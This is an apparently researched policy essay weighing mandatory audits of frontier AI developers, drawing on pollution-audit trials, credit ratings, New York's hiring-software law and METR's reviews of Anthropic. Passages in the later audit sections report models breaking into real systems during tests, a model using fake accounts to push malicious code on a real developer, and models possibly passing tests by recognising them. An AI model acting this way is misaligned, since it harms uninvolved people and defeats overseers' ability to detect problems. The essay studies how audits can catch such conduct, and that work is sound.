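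Amodei and the forecasters measure different losses. A company can lose its lead and many customers in six weeks, but society loses much less if a rival offers a similar model in the meantime. A developer may therefore resist a delay that would do the public little harm. However, dangerous capabilities and useful products may not arrive at the same time. Customers waiting for the delayed model may have to wait the full six weeks, even if AI research as a whole falls only days behind.

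### Delays that repeat

A single delay is easier to make up for than one that recurs with every model. Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Neither wait is an audit, but a law requiring an auditor's approval before a company could use each new model for research would cause a similar delay.

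Lifland estimates that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. This assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The later milestone is delayed more in each case because slowing AI research also delays the systems that would do the next round of research.

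*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates delays to a still later milestone, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is only two or three times the length of a single wait because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. This result doesn't independently support Lifland's, since it comes from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

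If superintelligence were otherwise three years away, a 126-day delay would be about 10% of the safe timetable. The race model treats every day of delay as a loss, but Lifland wants AI research to slow down and objects that a 60-day wait would delay it too little.

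## Whether audits reduce risk

The best evidence that audits can prevent harm comes from a randomised trial in India, where factories polluted less once their auditors had good reason to tell the truth. In the same trial, ordinary audits, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor, produced very unreliable reports. There has been no such trial of frontier AI audits. Outside assessors have uncovered real problems at AI companies, but nobody knows what share of the problems they miss.

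### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement on a sample of 473 plants, mostly textile factories. The researchers moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to the new arrangement and left the others under the old rules as a control group.

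Under the old rules, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the samples.

To learn the true pollution levels, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while the engineers found that only 41% were. The auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements.

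The new arrangement removed the plants' control over their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work properly. Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

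False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

The published figures also give a rough estimate of the detection rate. In the control group, 44.3% of the re-checked readings broke the limit, but auditors reported only 15.5% as violations, so they caught and reported at most 35% of violations. Under the new arrangement, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, for a rate of at most 86%. Both rates are maximums because some reported violations may have been false alarms.

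The more honest reports led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the control group. For one common measure of organic pollution in waste water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants influence the result, and the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

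The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly too high. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution where plants risked a severe penalty. An equally honest audit in Illinois might change less, because the fines there are small relative to the companies' size.

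Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions, and that the effect could fade over a longer period if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

Government inspections can also reduce harm. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared California workplaces that the state had picked at random for a safety inspection with similar workplaces that it had not picked. Injury rates at the picked workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others.

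### How the Gujarat scheme compares with vigilant incentives

The scheme resembles the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues recommend, because it pays every auditor but pays less to those whom a later check proves wrong. It also avoids the flaw of the adversarial incentive, since an auditor whose clients had no violations could still earn the full bonus. But under a vigilant incentive, an auditor who misses a violation loses the whole payment, whereas the least accurate auditors in Gujarat still earned two thirds as much as the most accurate.

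By itself, that penalty was too small to make honest auditing the more profitable choice. According to Duflo and colleagues, doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the old practice of barely measuring anything, but the least accurate auditors lost only 17,500 rupees compared with the most accurate. On average, an auditor who considered only that year's income would have kept inventing readings.

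In the first year, accuracy did not affect pay, yet auditors under the new arrangement reported more pollution than those in the control group. Random assignment may explain much of this, because a reputation for leniency no longer brought in clients. Auditors may also have feared that the regulator would strike them off after a bad re-check. Reported pollution then jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped too, though the researchers did not randomise their timing. They had too few plants to test each part of the scheme separately.

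The trial is therefore good evidence for the whole package but only indirect evidence for vigilant incentives. It also relied on a re-check that everyone could trust more than the original audit, since two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Frontier AI lacks such a re-check, and two teams looking for hidden dangers in the same model might reach different conclusions.

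### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Credit rating agencies are the best-known example of what can go wrong when companies pay for their own assessment. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the bank or company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, banks that turned mortgages into securities could hire whichever agency offered the highest ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

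Some of this was honest error, because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But the fees seem to have mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them. They also cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

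Audits that companies pay for can still be useful. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempting small American companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that an auditor attest to their internal controls saved them $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but cost them $719 million in earnings because some didn't fix weak controls. An oversight board inspects financial auditors' work and investors can sue the auditors, but AI auditors so far face little comparable oversight or liability.

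Rules against conflicts of interest may not be enough unless someone checks the audit reports. Gujarat limited an auditor to three years in a row at the same plant and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Falsification was still widespread, because hardly anybody checked the reports. Illinois's ban on result-based pay and California's ban on negotiating a job with a client during an audit could fail for the same reason.

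### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to mandate bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the audit results and tell applicants about the software.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. A rule of thumb in American discrimination law is that a ratio below 0.8 warrants further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

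Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might. The researchers confirmed 18 reports and 13 notices, with some later help from the employers.

Employers could easily avoid the requirement, because the law covers only software that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Publishing an audit could also be riskier than withholding it, because the fine was $500 to $1,500 a day, while a published ratio below 0.8 might become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish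 it.

An employer that has not published an audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such software or have found a legal exemption. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call null compliance. The small number of published audits therefore does not show how many employers broke the law, let alone how much of the software was biased.

The published audits are also a poor guide to how biased the tools are. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. If employers publish only flattering results, the public record will look good no matter how biased the software is.

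The New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and judged the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's own summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

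A government that overlooks this much would struggle to run a vigilant incentive. If it found one in 17 of the violations that auditors missed, it would have to pay auditors more than 17 times the extra cost of careful work.

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York, but its human recruiters may be more or less biased than the software. Illinois has avoided one of the city's mistakes by using computing power and revenue to define who needs an audit, which leaves much less room for interpretation.

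### What outside assessors have found at AI companies

The most informative outside reviews of a frontier developer so far come from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued in eight main claims that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. For instance, it claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

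*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) based METR's October verdict of low risk mainly on the models' limited capabilities. The reviewers put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

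The reason an audit finds a model safe matters as much as the finding. If the model is safe because it is well aligned, its more capable successors may be safe too, but if it is safe only because it could not do much harm, each improvement weakens the case for safety. An audit limited to whether the risk was acceptable would have recorded a pass and omitted this warning. The Illinois audit might not address whether the risk is acceptable, since it covers only whether a developer has followed its own framework.

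For METR's relatively light review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, that version included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

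Two further reviews in November concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

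These reviews have had some visible effects. In March, METR (2026) assessed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the company to update the public version to align with the second. In May, METR (2026) expected similar changes to an Anthropic report on automated research. Better risk reports reduce risk only if someone acts differently because of them.

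Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In July, after searching about 141,000 records of model activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. While assembling records for METR in August, it found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

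Outside testing can also do damage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The test exposed a serious problem, but some of the harm fell on people who had no part in it. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

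Critics doubt that assessors who depend on a developer's goodwill can restrain it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic despite these ties, but it is unclear whether it would be harsher if it did not need the company's permission to conduct its assessments.

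### How much auditors miss

Nobody has measured what share of problems frontier AI audits detect. That would require knowing how many problems exist, including the ones that every auditor missed.

One way to test whether audits find flaws is to plant one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. They could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send the model requests. This suggests that access matters a great deal. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than an unintended one.

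Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. The British institute found misconduct in nine of 43 runs, and at that rate ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing it. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, an auditor has only about a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs and needs about 3,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it. A popular model may run millions of times a day, so even behaviour this rare could do harm.

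More test runs will not help if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and the British institute tested them, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had become more aware of being evaluated. If the models had become more aware, fewer observed violations would mean that the tests had become worse at detecting them.

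Auditors also struggle to keep up with AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. According to a June progress report, METR (2026) and the research group Epoch AI have a test in which agents recreate complex programs, and current agents can complete tasks that would take people weeks. Reviews also take time, and METR's November verdict on automated research concerned models from mid-July, nearly four months earlier.

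The amount of evidence is another obstacle. In Anthropic's search of 481 million records, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer reading. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 working years, so the company used Claude to read them. But AI readers also make mistakes. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the AI models helping them repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The investigators made some of their main discoveries only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

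Ajeya Cotra, who took part in that investigation, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature given the state of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them. Her objection applies more strongly to audits that certify a model as safe than to checks of whether a company kept its promises.

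### How an audit can give false assurance

Approval from an auditor with a low detection rate is weak evidence that a developer is safe. Suppose that 30% of developers are unsafe and an auditor never fails a safe one. The table shows how many of the developers that pass are unsafe.

| Detection rate | Share of approved developers that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
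| 86% | 6% |

Even at a detection rate of 20%, the audit could cut expected harm by a fifth if every developer it catches fixes the problem. But that benefit disappears if the auditor's approval leads people to use the products 25% more, or to drop precautions of similar value. Any larger response makes the audit harmful, even before counting its fee.

Outside assessments can increase risk by giving false assurance, as credit rating agencies did with mortgage securities. Many investors bought the securities because of their top ratings, and would have been more careful if there had been no ratings. An AI audit could mislead people more subtly if it checks only paperwork and the public takes a favourable report to mean that the model is safe. A report that states what the auditor did not examine, as METR's reviews do, lowers this risk.

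### Designs with evidence behind them

The Gujarat results may not carry over to AI. Engineers know how to measure smoke, the law listed the pollutants and their limits, and the factories stayed where they were. Audits that judge whether a frontier model is safe still lack reliable tests, agreement on which risks matter and a reasonable idea of how people will use the system, all of which the Center for Democracy and Technology's overview implies they need.

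Audits of whether a company follows its own rules are much more like the audits in Gujarat, because a second team can check the first auditor's report against the same incident log or release decision. The Gujarat design would suit an audit like the one in Illinois fairly well. The state would assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and have another team repeat part of the work without warning. Illinois does none of this. It has mandated the arrangement that failed in Gujarat's control group, and relies on the developer's and auditor's concern for their reputations to make it work better.

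The evidence on judging the models themselves supports deep access more than any particular way of paying auditors. Internal examples changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, fuller data changed what the Hugging Face investigators found, and the one team without internal access failed to find the planted objective. These are only a few cases, and none measured a reduction in harm. The evidence is worst for New York's design, in which the companies decide whether the law applies to them and the city waits for complaints. Vigilant incentives have a sound theoretical argument and some indirect support from Gujarat, but nobody has tried them on AI auditors.

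## Ways to confine audits to high risks, and alternatives to mandates

An audit rule does the least damage if it applies only to developers who pose a danger when they rush. Nobody can observe that danger directly, so a government has to rely on an indirect sign, such as a developer's size, the result of a quick first check, the developer's own choice or the price an insurer charges.

The value of an audit rule depends heavily on how well the substitute tracks the danger. Suppose there are ten developers and each audit costs $10 million, including the cost of delay. Auditing either of the two dangerous developers prevents $40 million of harm on average, while auditing any of the others prevents $1 million. Auditing all ten would then leave society $12 million worse off, while auditing only the two dangerous ones would leave it $60 million better off. A rule that covered one dangerous developer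 and three of the others would gain only $3 million.

### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

Illinois decides which developers need audits by the computing power used in training and by annual revenue, both of which are fairly easy to check. The computing threshold is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and the revenue threshold exempts companies that might struggle to pay. Neither measures how careful a developer is, so a company with $400 million in revenue and a model as capable as any other needs no auditor even if it skips many safety checks.

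Computing thresholds also become outdated. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) points out that today's frontier models will soon be ordinary, so a fixed threshold will come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He also puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. At that rate, developers could reproduce a model's abilities with a fifth of the computing after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. A model that first took 10²⁶ operations would then take only 4 × 10²⁴, far below the Illinois threshold, so a fixed threshold can also miss small models with dangerous abilities.

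Technical change can also make a threshold miss new frontier models. According to Ball, many thresholds did not account for reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the initial stage. Developers also update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say which version a rule covers. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Illinois already does so in part, because it uses a computing threshold to identify developers and the audit examines the developer's framework. Companies change less often than models, but a company's size is an even weaker indicator of how dangerous any one product is.

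Brundage and colleagues suggest a threshold that moves with the technology. A company might count as one of the most advanced if, within the past year, it had produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. This would keep the group small without new legislation, but somebody would have to rank the systems. It would also release a company from the strictest audits when its rivals pull ahead, even though its models remain just as dangerous. A moving threshold suits unknown dangers, which are likely to appear first at the frontier, but a fixed test of what the model can do makes more sense for a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen.

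### Audits of different depth

A government could also audit every frontier developer lightly and reserve expensive audits for the greatest dangers. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
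|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; requests to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to model internals; training logs, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
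| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; verified hardware, several independent teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

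Auditors are also more independent at higher levels. At AAL-1 they disclose conflicts of interest, and from AAL-3 someone other than the company they audit must pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They leave open who should face the higher levels. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment in both began soon.

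It is difficult to choose the level of audit before the audit has measured the risk. Suppose one of ten developers is dangerous. Giving all ten a $3 million audit costs $30 million. A government could instead give each a $500,000 audit and reserve the deeper one for those it flags. If the first audit flags half of dangerous developers and a tenth of safe ones, the average total cost falls to about $9 million, but the dangerous developer misses the deeper audit half the time.

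The dangers that a light audit misses may be the worst, because they include hidden abilities and deliberate deception. A clean AAL-1 report is therefore a poor reason to exempt a developer from deeper auditing. It would be safer to set the audit level by how much damage an undetected problem could do.

### Random checks, milder penalties and expiry dates

Random checks save money without requiring anyone to judge who is dangerous, but they are as likely to skip a dangerous developer as a harmless one, and they weaken deterrence. Suppose auditors catch 60% of the unsafe developers they examine. If they examine only half of all developers, the overall detection rate falls to 30%. By the formulas of Bova and colleagues, developers with a speed advantage of 1.5 would then choose safety only if the risk of disaster were above 66%, compared with 41% if every developer were audited. Barring caught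 developers from the race, instead of slowing them to half the safe speed, would lower the 66% threshold to 54%.

Sampling works best when there are many similar things to check, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat. An auditor could examine a random selection of one company's release decisions or incident records. Sampling companies is riskier when there are only five or ten, because a company left out might be the most dangerous.

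Milder penalties do less damage when a rule is applied to the wrong developer. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated an institution that slows down every hasty developer. When they halved the penalty, the institution suppressed less of the haste that is worthwhile at low risk, but it also prevented less unsafe work in the dilemma zone. A lighter penalty is therefore most useful when a government suspects that its rule covers too many harmless cases.

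An expiry date on an audit mandate lets legislators act before they know the risk and forces them to reconsider later, though they may still keep the law. Congress set many surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date helps only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime, and when catastrophes are rare, a few years without one are little evidence of whether the law was necessary. Firms may also hesitate to train AI auditors if demand for them could disappear in three years.

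Brundage and colleagues want each audit certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when these change significantly. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically. This directs their effort to whatever has changed. But there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. Reviewing every update would put a company that updates weekly under constant review, while reviewing only large updates could let a series of small ones add up to a dangerous model that nobody had reviewed.

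### Public bodies for the most sensitive tests

Some tests produce dangerous information, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a weapon. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend that governments take a direct part in these tests. They compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union, in fields from aviation to company accounts.

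They ranked each regime by how uncertain the risks are, how much they threaten third parties, how expensive compliance is to verify and how sensitive the information is. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where a regime ranked high on these factors and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge the results. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

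Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly when testing for critical dangers requires access to an AI model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check governance and security, and run tests that only require sending requests to the model. This division could reduce leaks and conflicts of interest. It would not by itself exempt harmless developers from audits, because it only determines who does the auditing.

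The government would need perhaps hundreds of expert staff in the United States or the European Union. This estimate is very rough. Stein and colleagues scaled staff numbers from other fields to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200 people, while scaling from cybersecurity in nuclear power gives 1,250 to 2,000. Revenue may also be a poor guide to how many models need testing.

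The comparison shows who conducts audits but doesn't assess how well they do it. Aviation is one of its main examples of heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees certified much of the 737 MAX. A government that takes on the most sensitive AI tests without enough experts may also end up relying on the developer.

### Pledges that developers may refuse

Han and colleagues (2021) propose a way to target safety rules without knowing the risk. In their model, two developers race to build AI, and each decides beforehand whether to pledge to work safely in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that then breaks it is slowed down as punishment. A developer that refuses to pledge may work as fast as it likes.

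Developers willing to pledge will also hurry if their rival refuses. In the original race, a hasty developer could take the whole prize from a careful one. A developer that openly refuses no longer has that advantage over a rival willing to pledge, because the rival hurries too. The table gives each developer's average gain per round, as a multiple of B/W, the prize per round at the safe pace. As before, s is the speed advantage and p_r is the disaster risk.

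| | Against a rival willing to pledge | Against a rival that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to pledge | 1/2 | (1 − p_r)s/2 |
| Refuses | (1 − p_r)s/2 | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

The gains differ only when both developers are willing to pledge. Being willing therefore pays when 1/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2, which is the same as

**p_r > 1 − 1/s.**

This is also the threshold above which society, meaning the developers as a group, prefers safety. At a speed advantage of 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, two pledgers earn 0.5 each and two refusers earn 0.3 each, so developers have reason to pledge. At a risk of 0.1, the refusers earn 0.675 each, so developers have reason to refuse, and nobody punishes them for it. The government doesn't need to estimate the risk or the speed advantage.

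Punishment is still necessary against developers that pledge and then hurry. If it slows the betrayed developer much less than the cheat, the betrayed developer can win, and the cheat gains nothing by cheating. But if the cheat moves at 1.5 times the safe speed and punishment slows both developers by the full safe speed, the betrayed developer stops and the cheat wins at half the safe speed. Some developers therefore cheated in the simulations when punishment was inefficient. An outside institution can avoid this problem by imposing the penalty itself.

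In the simulations with pledges, even efficient punishment did not suppress fast development when it was worthwhile. When punishment was inefficient, pledges also reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone did. When risks were high, most developers worked safely without pledging.

These results assume that a rival or an institution sees every broken pledge after each round. In practice, somebody has to look for breaches, so the scheme narrows the group that needs auditing but still requires auditors. The pledge in the model is also demanding and its terms are fixed, whereas Illinois compels large developers to publish a framework but leaves them much freedom over what to promise. Finally, the model has only two developers in each race. If a pledge among ten companies required unanimous agreement, one refusal would release the other nine.

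The pledge scheme mostly fails when outsiders bear the harm, because the model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The scheme makes developers act in their common interest, which may be very different from everyone else's. At a speed advantage of 4, with harm to outsiders worth ten times the prize, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 7% to 92%. Developers have reason to pledge only above 75%, so the scheme covers about a fifth of the zone. Below 75% they openly refuse to pledge, and the rules forbid anyone to punish them.

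Han and colleagues defended this focus in their 2020 paper on incentives by writing that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than on people collectively. That may be true of a faulty product that ruins its maker's reputation, but not of an engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack.

### Rewards for careful developers

In the 2020 paper, careful developers can also reward one another with help, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. If the giver loses x of its speed and the receiver gains y, rewarding is risk-dominant over haste when

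**p_r > 1 − (1 + y − x)/(3s).**

When the speed advantage is 1.5, help that costs 0.3 and provides 1 lowers the threshold from 78% to 62%. Help that costs as much as it provides doesn't change the threshold.

Punishment can work even when the punisher loses as much as the offender. If both lose x and the speed advantage is s, the payoffs in the paper give a threshold of about 1 − 1/(3s − 2x), although the printed condition multiplies two terms where it should divide them. With s = 1.5 and x = 1, the threshold is 60%. Greater losses can lower it to 33%, where society's preference changes, but no further. Unlike highly efficient punishment, this kind therefore does not suppress haste that benefits society.

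Rewards avoid overregulation because they are hard to sustain. A careful developer that accepts help without giving any does better than one that helps, so helpers soon become rare. Hasty developers can then return wherever haste gives them an advantage, including in the dilemma zone. In that zone, rewards did better than punishment only when helping slowed the helper a lot but sped up the rival even more, for example when a developer lowered its own speed by 1.5 to raise a rival's by 3.

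Han and colleagues would reserve strong penalties for technologies that are clearly dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. For other technologies, a government could offer the rewards itself, which would spare careful developers the cost of helping rivals. Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in public procurement. A developer that refused an audit would lose government contracts but could still sell to everyone else. This restricts developers less than a mandate would, but it may have little effect on those with many private customers.

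### Legal protection for developers who opt in

Ball would instead reward developers with protection from lawsuits. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one and submit to yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue it in tort (for wrongful injury or loss) over harm that others cause by misusing its models. The developer would remain liable for reckless or deceitful conduct, and for harm from its own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during internal testing.

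Ball draws on Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets and adds a safeguard against lenient regulators. If the commission revokes a private regulator's licence for negligence, all of that regulator's clients lose their protection from lawsuits, so developers have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax. The commission could find this threat hard to carry out if one regulator certified most of the leading developers, because revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

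He argues that society does not hold electricity companies liable for what criminals do with electricity, and that AI will become just as fundamental. Leaving the matter to the courts would also let judges and juries without technical expertise set the first safety standards. And lawsuits compensate people inefficiently, since only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

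A developer will join an opt-in scheme only if the protection from lawsuits is worth more to it than the certification costs. The scheme therefore tends to attract the developers that fear lawsuits most, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A reckless start-up with few assets, for example, could not pay large damages anyway, so it gains little by joining.

Even voluntary certification can cause overregulation if it protects developers from liability. Suppose it costs $3 million a year and reduces the expected harm from misuse from $10 million to $8 million, so society loses $1 million. A developer that would otherwise have to compensate victims in full still saves $7 million by joining, while the victims lose their compensation. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would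 remain liable for larger disasters, although damages from the very largest could exceed what any company could pay.

In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht objects that the scheme depends on developers continuing to fear liability. If legislators made the law more predictable, careful developers would have less reason to join. He also fears that officials who leave oversight to private bodies will stop learning about the technology, even though only the state can intervene in an emergency. The private bodies could not stop a dangerous release, and developers who expect their models to transform the world may not worry much about later lawsuits.

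The objection about state capacity is especially serious because Ball's commission has to recognise when a private regulator has been negligent, which a government that has lost its own expertise could not do. The objection that nobody can stop a release also applies to the Illinois audit. Leicht doesn't reject private governance altogether, but wants the state to build its own capacity at the same time. Ball also had an interest, since when he wrote the paper he was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813.

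Customers might favour audited AI even without legal incentives. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models competition between an AI system that seeks its users' approval and one that checks each of its own actions for harm. The self-checking system can win if enough users have already adopted it and users learn enough from one another's experience. But users may also adopt it when its check ignores harms the community cares about. For example, a system that checks mainly for dishonesty might grant a greedy request that would harm others years later. Once everyone uses that system, they have no other system to compare it with that would expose the problem.

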